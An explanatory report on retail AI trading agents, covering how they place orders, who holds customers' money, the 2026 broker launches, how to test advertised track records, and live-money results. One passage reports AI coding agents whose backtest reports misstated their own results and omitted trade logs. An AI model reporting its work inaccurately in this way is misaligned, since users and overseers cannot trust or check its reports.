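# Consumer protection for AI trading agents sold to retail investors

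## What is being sold and how an AI trading agent places a trade

A trading agent is software that decides on and places trades for a user, with or without the user's approval of each trade. Banks and hedge funds have used such software for decades. In 2026, several American brokers and crypto exchanges began offering it to retail users, who trade their own money and have no professional status. Many of the new agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer can set one up by typing a request in ordinary English. Other sellers, some legitimate and some not, had already been offering "trading bots" to retail users for years. Anyone judging one of these products needs to know what it trades, how its orders reach a market and who holds the customer's money.

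### What the agents trade

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March trades at 40 cents, a user can buy 100 "yes" contracts for $40. If the bank cuts rates, the user receives $100, a profit of $60. If it does not, the user loses the $40. Before fees, the user breaks even on average when the true chance of a cut is 40%, and makes money over many such trades only by buying when the true chance is higher than the price implies. A fee of 2 cents a contract would raise the break-even chance to 42%. The user can also sell early. If the price rises to 55 cents before the bank's meeting, the user can sell the 100 contracts for $55.

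For every "yes" contract, someone else holds the matching "no", which in this case cost about 60 cents, and the two stakes together fund the $1 payout. One side's gain is therefore the other side's loss, and after fees the traders as a group lose money. Shareholders can all profit when companies grow, but event contracts have no comparable growth to raise the returns of the average trader or the average agent. They are still popular. Robinhood (2025), an online broker, reported that more than 1 million of its customers traded 11 billion contracts in roughly the first year it offered them.

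Crypto trading comes in two main forms, spot trading and perpetual futures. In spot trading the user buys the coin itself, so $500 of bitcoin becomes $450 if the price falls by 10%. A perpetual future is a contract that follows the coin's price and never expires. The user puts down a deposit, called margin, and takes a position several times larger. With $500 of margin and tenfold leverage the position is $5,000, so the same 10% fall wipes out the whole deposit. The exchange will usually close the position before that point. Holders on one side also make regular "funding" payments to the other, which keep the contract's price close to the coin's.

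Three regulators matter for these products. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, swaps and similar contracts, including the event contracts and perpetual futures sold on American exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stocks and other securities, and the brokers and advisers who deal in them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises and supervises financial firms and polices how they promote investments to the public.

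### Following one order

One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock it calls ROAR each time the price drops 2% or more in a day. The user links an AI application such as Claude or ChatGPT to a Robinhood account, then types the instruction into the application.

The application passes the sentence to the language model with a list of tools, which are short descriptions of the requests the broker will accept. A language model only produces text, so it cannot buy anything on its own, but it can write a request in a set format that names a tool and fills in the details. The application sends that request to the broker and returns the broker's answer to the model as text. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, point to this step as the one that turns a text generator into a system that can act for the user.

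The early tool list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, which covered only stocks, shows how an order is placed. The model first gets a quote from the broker with the current price and the previous close. If ROAR closed at $50 and now trades at $48.80, it has fallen 2.4% and the condition is met. The model can then call a review tool, which simulates the order and returns any warnings, and then a separate tool to place the order. If the user has told the agent to act without asking, it can place the trade without confirmation.

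Something also has to wake the model up. A language model computes only when an application calls it, so the words "each time" in the instruction depend on a timer or a price alert that starts a new run. With a timer that fires once each morning, the agent will miss a fall at noon that has reversed by the close. Robinhood has announced a feature for standing instructions, called Loops, which the comparison site Finder still lists as coming soon. (Finder earns money from some of the companies it features.)

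Agents connect to a broker or exchange in one of two ways. The older way uses an API key, a secret code that the exchange issues to the account holder and the bot uses to authenticate each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests one program accepts from another.) On many crypto exchanges, the user chooses whether the key permits reading balances, trading, or withdrawing money. A bot seller who holds a key with withdrawal rights can empty the account, and trading does not require those rights. The newer way uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services. The user signs in to the broker and approves the link, and the agent can then use any tool the broker has listed. At Robinhood, a linked agent can read all the customer's accounts but can trade in only one, which the customer opens and funds for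 the purpose.

The broker then handles the order like any other, checking that the account has the money and sending the order to a market. Exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and to sell at each price, and match a new order against the best offers on the other side. The spread is the gap between the best price to buy at and the best price to sell at. Suppose the order book for the earlier event contract shows 60 "yes" contracts for sale at 40 cents and another 40 at 42 cents. An agent that orders 100 at the going price pays $24 for the first 60 and $16.80 for the other 40, or $40.80 in all. The break-even chance rises from 40% to 40.8% because the order was larger than the best offer. Slippage is the difference between the price a strategy assumed and the price it got. A retail stock order often never reaches an exchange's book, because the broker sends it to a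 trading firm that fills it directly.

Settlement, the final exchange of money and asset, depends on the product. American stocks settle one business day after the trade. An event contract settles when the exchange declares the outcome under its written rules and pays $1 or nothing. A crypto exchange records a spot trade in its own ledger, and the coins move on the blockchain only if the user withdraws them.

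### Fixed rules and language models

The ROAR instruction does not need a language model, because a few lines of ordinary code could compare two prices and send an order. Most of the bots sold to the public before 2026 did roughly that. A fixed-rule bot gives the same output whenever it gets the same data, so a tester can read the rule, run it on past prices and know that the customer will get the same bot that was tested.

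In another of Robinhood's sample instructions, the user asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. No preset rule determines which companies qualify, so the model chooses them, and its choices may change on a second run or after the AI company replaces it with a newer version. Finder cites an academic review that documents agents inventing facts and acting on manipulated sources. However, a language-model agent can respond to events that no one wrote a rule for, such as a court ruling or a resignation, and that ability is most of what the sellers are offering.

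A product labelled "AI" may run a model at each trade, follow a rule written in ordinary code, or mix the two. For example, a language model may write a rule once, which ordinary code then follows. A reviewer can ask the seller whether a model runs at each trade, which model it is, and what happens to the strategy when that model changes. If the seller says no model runs, it should be able to state the rule.

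### Who holds the money, who decides and who earns

The products on sale fall into five groups.

| Product | Who holds the money | Who decides on trades | Who earns, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bot | The fraudster | Nobody; there may be no trades | The fraudster, from deposits |
| Subscription bot or signals | The user's own exchange or broker | The seller's rule or model; with signals, the user has the last word | The seller, from a regular fee and sometimes referral commissions |
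| Outside agent linked to a brokerage account | The broker | An AI company's model, on the user's instructions | The AI company, from subscriptions or usage; the broker, from trades |
| Platform's own agent | The broker | A model or rule set inside the platform, on the user's instructions | The broker, from trades; AI and data companies, from usage and subscriptions |
| Agent with a crypto wallet | Whoever controls the wallet's private key | The model or program that can use the key | The developer, from fees or a token; the blockchain's operators, from transaction fees |

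A fake bot is a front for theft. The customer sends money, usually crypto, to an address that the seller supplies, and a website then shows a balance that grows every day. When the customer tries to withdraw, the seller first demands a "tax" or a "release fee". There may be no algorithm to evaluate, so it is more useful to check whether the money is in an account that the customer opened, in their own name, at a firm on a regulator's register.

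With a subscription bot, the customer's money stays at their exchange and the seller gets an API key. With a signal service, the seller sends messages such as "buy at 40 cents" and the customer places the trade. In both cases the seller collects the fee whether or not the customer profits. A seller who also takes referral commissions from an exchange may earn more when customers trade more.

Brokers also have an interest in customers trading more. Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades and, The Information explains, is instead paid by the trading firms and exchanges that receive its customers' orders. Trading activity brought in most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. When a customer links an outside agent, the customer or the AI company pays to run the model, so the extra orders cost the broker little. By Robinhood's account, it also has little exposure to an agent's bad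 decisions, because it treats every trade the agent places as the customer's decision.

A platform's own agent removes the linking step and adds more parties to pay. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the user named an agent and chose from two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Robinhood planned to offer the cheapest model free until the end of the year and to charge for the others by the amount of text they process. Outside companies also sell data feeds for the agent inside the app, mostly for $5 to $10 a month.

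Agents that control a crypto wallet trade without a broker. A wallet's private key is the secret number that authorises payments from it, and software that can use the key can trade on blockchain exchanges at any hour. It can also send everything in the wallet to the wrong address. No intermediary firm can refuse the transaction, and in most cases nobody can reverse it. The most important fact about such a product is who else has a copy of the key, and the seller's description may leave this out.

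### The 2026 launches and the number of users

The large platforms introduced trading through AI agents within about three months of one another. The first was the broker Public, which began rolling out its Agents on March 31, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents on May 27, and the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced Coinbase for Agents on June 11. In late June the financial company SoFi launched Composer, which follows rules that the customer sets and can first backtest, or simulate on past data. Composer is closer to a fixed-rule bot than the others. Sources describe Public differently. Miczulski says its agents stay inside its own app, while Roberts lists it with eToro and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* also lists Webull and notes the absence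 of older brokers such as Schwab.

Robinhood's in-app agent followed on September 29. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026) said only that it was "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. On the company's October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev described it as available, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

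Robinhood also has the most public data. The Information reported that its customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, about one for every 400 customers. The count passed 150,000 by late September, and Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades. Tenev put the total held in the accounts at over $250 million in October, on a platform holding nearly $400 billion. If that total and Finder's count date from about the same weeks, the average account holds around $1,250. Such small balances fit what a Robinhood executive told The Information in the summer, which was that most customers were experimenting, some used the agent mainly for research, and a few were racing agents against each other or against themselves.

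Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, and the number has been widely repeated, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure is about 200 requests per account per day, most of them presumably not trades.

The range of assets the agents can trade has widened since the spring. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) supported only stocks and listed options, crypto, event contracts and futures as coming soon. It has since added options and crypto, but Finder's review, written after the September announcements, lists event contracts and futures as unsupported. Robinhood customers can buy event contracts themselves but cannot yet have a linked agent do it for them. Webull's linked agents already trade both futures and event contracts. Robinhood has a growing reason to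 follow because it now part-owns an event-contract exchange, Rothera, which reached annualised revenue of at least $100 million in its first full quarter, according to 金融界's transcript.

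## Testing a claimed track record

Sellers of trading agents advertise past results, such as a yearly return, a win rate or a chart of a growing balance. Some come from real accounts, and others come from a backtest on past data or from paper trading, in which the agent reacts to live prices but places no orders. The legal term for results not earned in a real account is "hypothetical performance", which has its own advertising rules.

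A reviewer should ask the seller for the dates of the test, the number of strategies tried, the trade prices the simulation assumed and the full record of every account. Asking in that order makes sense because a reviewer can reject a test with the wrong dates before looking at any trades.

### The dates of the test

Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade, which inflates the results. It often starts with a small coding mistake. For example, a rule may use the day's closing price to decide whether to buy, and the simulation may then execute the purchase at that same price. In reality, the market has closed by the time that price is known.

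*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) shows how much future data can inflate a trading rule's results. Gencay planted a rule that used each stock's return one day early. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns, was 34.7. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 scored 0.98 over the same five years. Gencay advises suspecting the data whenever a Sharpe ratio reaches 10.

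Unlike ordinary code, a language model may have already learned the outcome of a test period that falls before its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. It also reports that the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that market conditions also change between two periods, so memory may not explain the whole fall. A method called FinCAD estimates the effect of memory more directly by subtracting what a prompt makes the model recall, which cut inflated returns by up to 67.1%.

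Backtests on event contracts that have already resolved are especially easy to get wrong. The earlier contract on a March rate cut traded at 40 cents. Suppose the bank did cut rates, and the seller runs the backtest in December with a model whose training data extends to June. The model may put the chance of a cut at 95% because its training data included the news. The simulation then buys at 40 cents and records a profit of 60 cents. Over several hundred resolved contracts, the same error produces a superb record even though the model didn't forecast any of the outcomes.

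A web search can leak the answer even when the model does not have it. Many agents read the news before they trade, so a tester will use a search engine's date filter to request only pages from before the simulated date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this method on 393 resolved forecasting questions. Google's filter let through important later information for 71% of the questions, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo did worse. Some pages had an old publication date but newer text, and others linked to recent stories.

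The same study measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean documents, hardly better than that, and 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it.

Removing pages that contain later facts would not fully keep hindsight out of a test on past markets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a search engine ranks old pages with today's algorithm, so pages that later proved important may appear first. Testing on a frozen archive is safer. *Hindcast* (2026), for instance, replays resolved markets with only the Reddit posts that existed at the simulated date, and compares the agent's forecast with the market price at that moment. But next year's model will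 have trained on this year's outcomes, so a seller who switches to a newer model cannot simply rerun the old test and advertise the result.

The dates also show how long the test ran, which affects the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one. For a strategy with no real edge, the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is 1 for one year of data and 2 for three months. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its result is two standard errors above zero.

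Published tests are usually far shorter. The research system TradingAgents reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Google and Amazon shares. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reports that those figures came from the first three months of 2024, while all three stocks were rallying. It also cites a re-test of another system, FinMem, whose 23% gain on Microsoft stock became a 22% loss after the testers changed the dates slightly and included trading costs. An agent that mostly holds stocks will look skilled in any rising market, as will an agent that buys favourites in event contracts during a quarter when few unlikely things happen.

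Evidence accumulates faster for event contracts because many resolve within days, but confirming a small edge still takes many trades. If an agent buys contracts at 50 cents that truly win 52% of the time, the standard error of its win rate over n contracts is 50 divided by the square root of n, in percentage points. The 2-point edge therefore equals two standard errors only after 2,500 contracts. Those contracts must also be independent, and 200 contracts on the results of one election are closer to a handful of independent bets than to 200.

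### The number of strategies tried

If a seller tests 100 worthless strategies on the same data, a few will do well by luck, and the seller can advertise the best of them. A standard formula estimates how good the best one will look:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of strategies, s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. The function z(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of values are less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

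For N = 100, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. When every strategy is worthless, s is the standard error. On one year of data it is 1, so the best of 100 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, more than twice that of the S&P 500 fund in Gencay's test. On three months of data the figure is about 5. It rises slowly with the number of tries. On one year of data, 10 tries give about 1.6 and 1,000 give about 3.3.

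The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. A hundred small variations on one idea tend to win and lose together, so they count as fewer than a hundred independent strategies.

The same thing happens with resolved contracts. Suppose a seller takes 50 contracts that all traded at 50 cents and tries 100 rules for choosing "yes" or "no", each no better than a coin toss. The typical rule gets 25 right, but the best will probably get about 34 by chance, for a win rate of 68% and a return of 36% before fees.

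A seller may not realise how many strategies were tested to produce the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 versions of an agent. Language models also vary from run to run, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) explains, so a developer might run each version five times and then pick the best of the 60 results. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test period. An agent that designs strategies can try a hundred in one session. In Gencay's experiment the software recorded every attempt automatically, which is the most reliable way to get a count.

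With the count in hand, a reviewer can apply the deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published in 2014. It estimates how confident one can be that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than luck and searching would produce:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR₀ is the expected best from the previous formula, T is the number of periods, and Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. Skew and kurt (kurtosis) describe the shape of the returns. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses, such as buying contracts at 95 cents, has negative skew, which lowers its score.

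For example, after 102 recorded trials, the best strategy from Gencay's own agent had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, compared with an expected best of 1.21 from luck alone. The standard error on five years of data is about 0.45, so the gap of 0.48 is about 1.07 standard errors. That corresponds to a probability of 0.86, below the usual requirement of 0.95. On data the agent had not used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

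The probability of backtest overfitting tests the process used to select a strategy, not the winning strategy itself. The tester divides the history into blocks (16 in Gencay's version), picks the strategy that did best on half of them, and checks how it ranks among all the candidates on the other half. The tester repeats this for all 12,870 ways of splitting the blocks in half. The probability is the share of splits in which the selected strategy ranks in the bottom half of the candidates. Gencay got 0.83 for a search over nine versions of textbook strategies, so picking the past winner was worse than picking at random.

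A strategy can have a low probability and still not make money. The search with 102 trials scored 0.01 because its winner kept beating the other candidates, most of which lost money, even as its own profit nearly disappeared. Neither statistic detects look-ahead bias. The rule that used the next day's returns got a perfect deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, which is another reason to settle the dates first.

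Many sellers will be unable to supply the returns of every rejected version, and without those returns a reviewer cannot calculate either number. As the next best option, the reviewer can ask for results on contracts that opened after the seller last changed the strategy.

### The prices the simulation assumed

A backtest has to assume a price for each trade, and the easiest choice is the price the exchange displayed. This does little harm for a heavily traded stock, but the displayed price of an event contract may be that of the last trade, which could be hours old, or the midpoint of the spread. Suppose the display shows 40 cents, the cheapest contract for sale costs 44 cents, and the true chance of a $1 payout is 42%. The backtest would show an average profit of 2 cents a contract, while a real customer would lose an average of 2 cents.

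Most event contracts trade very little. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket, a crypto-based exchange for event contracts, between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The average trading volume was $108,866 per market, but the median was $5,817. A backtest that puts $500 into the median market assumes that one customer could have made about 9% of all the trades there by value without moving the price.

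A simulation that ignores the time a trading system takes to decide will also credit it with trades on mispricings that had already disappeared. Yang's master's thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), found that mispricings within a single market disappeared in a median of 3.6 seconds. Some systems have several language-model agents debate before each decision, and Nguyen and Pham put the delay at one to three seconds per round.

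The reviewer should ask whether the simulation bought at the best offer or at the displayed price, how many contracts were available at that price, and how long the agent took to respond. If the seller stored only displayed prices, the reviewer can deduct a typical spread from every trade and see what profit is left. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after.

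A track record that a seller calls "live" may still come from simulated trades. LiveTradeBench, a research benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined, feeds agents real-time market data but simulates the trades and leaves out fees and spreads. Live data prevents look-ahead bias, but only real orders show what prices a customer would get.

### The full account record

A seller who opens 20 accounts and closes the losing ones can mislead buyers with a genuine statement from one of the remaining accounts. Olas, the project behind several agents that trade event contracts, wrote in its *Q4 2025 Round Up* (2025) that "selected" prediction agents had reached up to about 74% accuracy. To judge that figure, a buyer would need to know how many agents there were and how the rest did.

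Backtests can also leave out failures. A stock test that uses today's list of companies omits those that have since gone bankrupt. A similar problem arises with event contracts when a seller tests only on markets that became popular, since interest often surges after surprising news. The paper on FinCon, another research system, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, a filter nobody could have applied at the start of the test. Sellers may also drop contracts that the exchange cancelled or whose outcome is in dispute, although a real customer's money would have been tied up in them.

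A list of closed trades can hide losses. An agent that sells its winning positions and keeps its losing ones can report a run of profits while its losses remain in open positions. The record should include those positions, valued at the price the agent could sell them for today. It should also show deposits and withdrawals, because an account that grows from $1,000 to $1,500 has lost $100 if the owner added $600.

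Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so a seller can share its wallet addresses and let anyone check its trades. For a brokerage account, the reviewer should ask for the broker's own statements, not screenshots or a spreadsheet.

Customers who ask an agent to run the backtest need the same records. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four AI coding agents build stock backtests for a simulated investor, using data the agents found themselves. The agents did not deliver trades that reproduced their reported returns in any of the 120 sessions. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but in 29 of those the agent had supplied no trade log or no prices, so nobody could have checked the result. One report put the largest fall from a peak at 18.96%, within the investor's 20% limit, but the agent's own data gave 21.91%. Most of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute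 limit, so they might do better with more time. Still, the finding about satisfaction is a reason not to judge a backtest by how professional the report looks.

### Win rates and the Polystrat figures

Sellers like to quote win rates, which are easy to understand and easy to raise. Before fees, an agent that pays 95 cents for contracts worth $1 if they win, and wins 90% of the time, loses an average of 5 cents a contract, while one that pays 10 cents and wins 15% of the time makes an average of 5 cents. A win rate is informative only alongside the average price paid, which gives the break-even win rate (95% for contracts bought at 95 cents).

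PolyPocket, a site that tracks Polymarket wallets, lists one with a 90.6% win rate over 4,000 trades and a loss of about $4,400. The wallet paid more than 90 cents in 73% of its trades, for shares that pay $1 if they win. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, can also be high without a profit. Someone who always backs the favourite when it is priced at 80 cents will be right about 80% of the time if those prices are fair, and will earn nothing on average.

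Polystrat, an agent that trades on Polymarket for its users, shows how performance figures reach the public. Olas launched it in February 2026, and *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026) announced it as a product for "everyday people". Two figures have since circulated, a 376% return on a single trade and an accuracy of about 70%. Both trace back to a CoinDesk article of March 15, 2026, *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, which other crypto sites reposted.

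Polystrat's own team supplied the data behind the 376% figure, which was the highest return on any single trade out of more than 4,200 in about a month. A contract bought at 21 cents that pays $1 returns 376%. At fair prices, about one in five such purchases would win, so an agent with no skill could easily produce the same figure.

David Minarsch, chief executive of the company that builds Polystrat, told CoinDesk that "prediction tools", meaning AI models combined with custom workflows, had historically reached accuracy "up to 70% and higher". The 70% was not a result for Polystrat itself. More usefully, the article reported that just over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit. Minarsch presented this as more than double the share for human traders, which may well be true, but it also means that most of the agents were not making money.

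Two weeks later Minarsch told crypto.news that Polystrat itself had an accuracy of 56% to 69%, and that the agents were "not yet at a fleet-wide break even". Both statements can be true, because agents that paid an average of 65 cents for contracts that won 60% of the time would lose money despite being right more often than wrong. The result for the whole fleet matters most to prospective customers, who have no way of choosing the agent that will turn out best.

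Counting trades also overstates the evidence. In its *Q1 2026 Roundup* (2026), Olas reported nearly 14,700 trades across 1,750 markets, or about eight per market. Trades in the same market depend on the same outcome, so the sample is much closer to 1,750 than to 14,700. Olas also encourages users to share their wins on X and pays rewards in its own token for running an agent. A reviewer should ignore the shared wins and ask for trading profit separately from the rewards.

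### What reviews of published backtests found

Academic researchers have more reason than most sellers to document their tests, yet several 2026 reviews found serious gaps in their work. Xu and colleagues judged 18 studies of language-model trading on six questions, though some questions did not apply to every study. A study earned full marks on a question only if it documented every required item in all the relevant experiments.

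| Question | Studies judged | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did decisions use only information available at the time? | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Could the model have learned the outcomes in training? | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How did the developers choose the assets? | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| What trading costs did the returns include? | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How did the developers choose the settings, and did they repeat the runs? | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
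| Did the test cover more than one kind of market? | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

None of the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed corrected its results for the number of strategies tried. Of ten that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand, so the counts do not show how common these problems are across the field. They judged each study by what it documented, so a poorly documented test may still have been sound.

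Nguyen and Pham checked 14 systems, several of which Xu and colleagues also reviewed, against five minimum standards. None of the eight systems with published trading results met more than two. The two reviews disagree in places. Nguyen and Pham credit TradingAgents with controlling for what the model learned in training, while Xu and colleagues found no disclosure on the subject. A buyer can avoid relying on either review for this by asking for the model's name, its training cutoff and the first date of the test.

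In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group of 80 studies. Of these, 47 reported trading costs, 48 explained how they chose assets or handled failed companies, and 50 described how they separated test data by time. These results look much better than those of Xu and colleagues, but the survey counted whether a study reported each item at all, while Xu and colleagues asked whether the reporting was complete. A seller can likewise mention fees in a footnote without including all of them in the advertised return.

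### What a credible record contains

Xu and colleagues propose a protocol for researchers, and most of it works for a product on sale. Adapted to a trading agent, a credible record would contain:

- A description of the strategy, dated before the test began, that names the markets, the starting capital and the measure of success. Any later change appears with its date.
- The exact version of the language model and its training cutoff, with confirmation that customers get the same version.
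- A count of every version tried, including the abandoned ones, and the results of at least three complete runs of the final one.
- Every account that ran the strategy, including closed accounts, with all deposits, withdrawals and open positions.
- A log of each trade with the time of the decision, the price the agent saw, the price it got, the quantity and the fees.
- Returns after all costs, next to those of a simple alternative over the same dates. For stocks this could be an index fund. For event contracts, it could be buying the favourite in the same markets.
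- Separate results for different periods, including at least one that went badly for the strategy.

The comparison with a simple alternative is easy to overlook. In one of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with randomly chosen weights gained 23% over nine years, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 249%. A seller could have advertised the 23% gain as a profitable record on unseen data.

The reviewer should then recalculate the return from the trade log. This takes a spreadsheet and an hour or two, and doesn't require judging the strategy. If the result does not match the advertised return, the seller should explain the difference before the reviewer considers the rest of the record.

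Most of the agents that brokers launched in 2026 are too new to have a long record, and an agent that follows each customer's instructions has no single record. A seller in that position can reasonably say it does not know whether customers will make money. The reviewer should then judge the product on its costs and controls and give no weight to the performance claims.

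## What agents have earned in live and leak-free tests

When a seller has no usable record, a buyer can look at what similar agents have earned in independent tests. Some researchers gave language models real money to trade. Others ran backtests that withheld anything published after each simulated trade. Most agents in these tests lost money or earned less than a simple alternative. A few did well, usually over a few weeks.

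### Six models on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. The models traded without human approval from January 12 to March 9, 2026, making a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. They could search the web, keep notes and put up to 15% of the account into any one market. From February 9 they also traded on Polymarket with real money.

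| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return, 4 weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, about $14,400 of their combined $60,000. The Polymarket losses were much smaller, but that test lasted half as long and the models placed far fewer trades. The models could also search the whole exchange on Polymarket, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of contracts. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had picked better markets on Polymarket or had just happened to get better prices.

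Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were in weather markets, so the test mostly measured how well the models could forecast temperatures and snow. It is weaker evidence about agents that trade on elections or interest rates. Models that did more research did not earn more, and this finding may apply more widely. A seller who advertises how many sources an agent reads has not shown that the reading improves returns.

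The Grok 4.20 account shows how misleading a short live record can be. On February 6, after 17 days of correct predictions, it stood at $11,555, a gain of 15.5% in under four weeks. A seller could have advertised that gain with a genuine screenshot. On February 11 the account lost 9% in about five hours, when several related positions settled against it together, and it finished the test down 20%.

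### Real money in crypto

In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research lab Nof1, six models traded crypto with $10,000 of real money each. It lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's figures imply.)

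*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own crypto. In each account, an agent running a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens based on jokes or internet culture, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account ended with 49% of its deposit.

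Profits were hard to earn in the contest because each trade cost 2.3% and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the crypto they had deposited, which suggests that the larger accounts lost much less than the typical one. These results therefore don't mean that every crypto agent will halve a deposit in three weeks.

The same team's second platform let users set up agents to trade perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, against 53% of the retail accounts. The retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders. But the simulation left out slippage and funding payments, so the agents would probably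 have done worse with real money. They would have lost money even without fees. Barton and colleagues built both platforms and had an interest in reporting profits, which makes the losses easier to believe.

### Beta and alpha in stock tests

A stock-trading agent can make money just because the market rises. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return that this movement does not explain:

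return = cash rate + beta × (market return − cash rate) + alpha

Suppose cash pays 4% and the market returns 12%. An agent with a beta of 0.5 should earn 4% + 0.5 × (12% − 4%), or 8%. If it earns 8%, its alpha is zero, and the customer could have got the same return by keeping half the money in an index fund and half in cash. If it earns 10%, its alpha is 2%.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* applied a fuller version of this formula to 91 backtests by six small and mid-size models. This version also removes returns that come from favouring small companies, growth stocks or recent winners. The agents traded 56 large US stocks in three periods, saw each headline only after its publication time and paid realistic trading costs. StockBench, a 2025 benchmark, had avoided the memory problem by testing only on the months after each model's training cutoff, which left it with a short sample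 from one market.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The next table shows each model's average return in runs that hid the companies' names.

| Period | Fund tracking the S&P 500 | Worst to best model | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market (to November 11) | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
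| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

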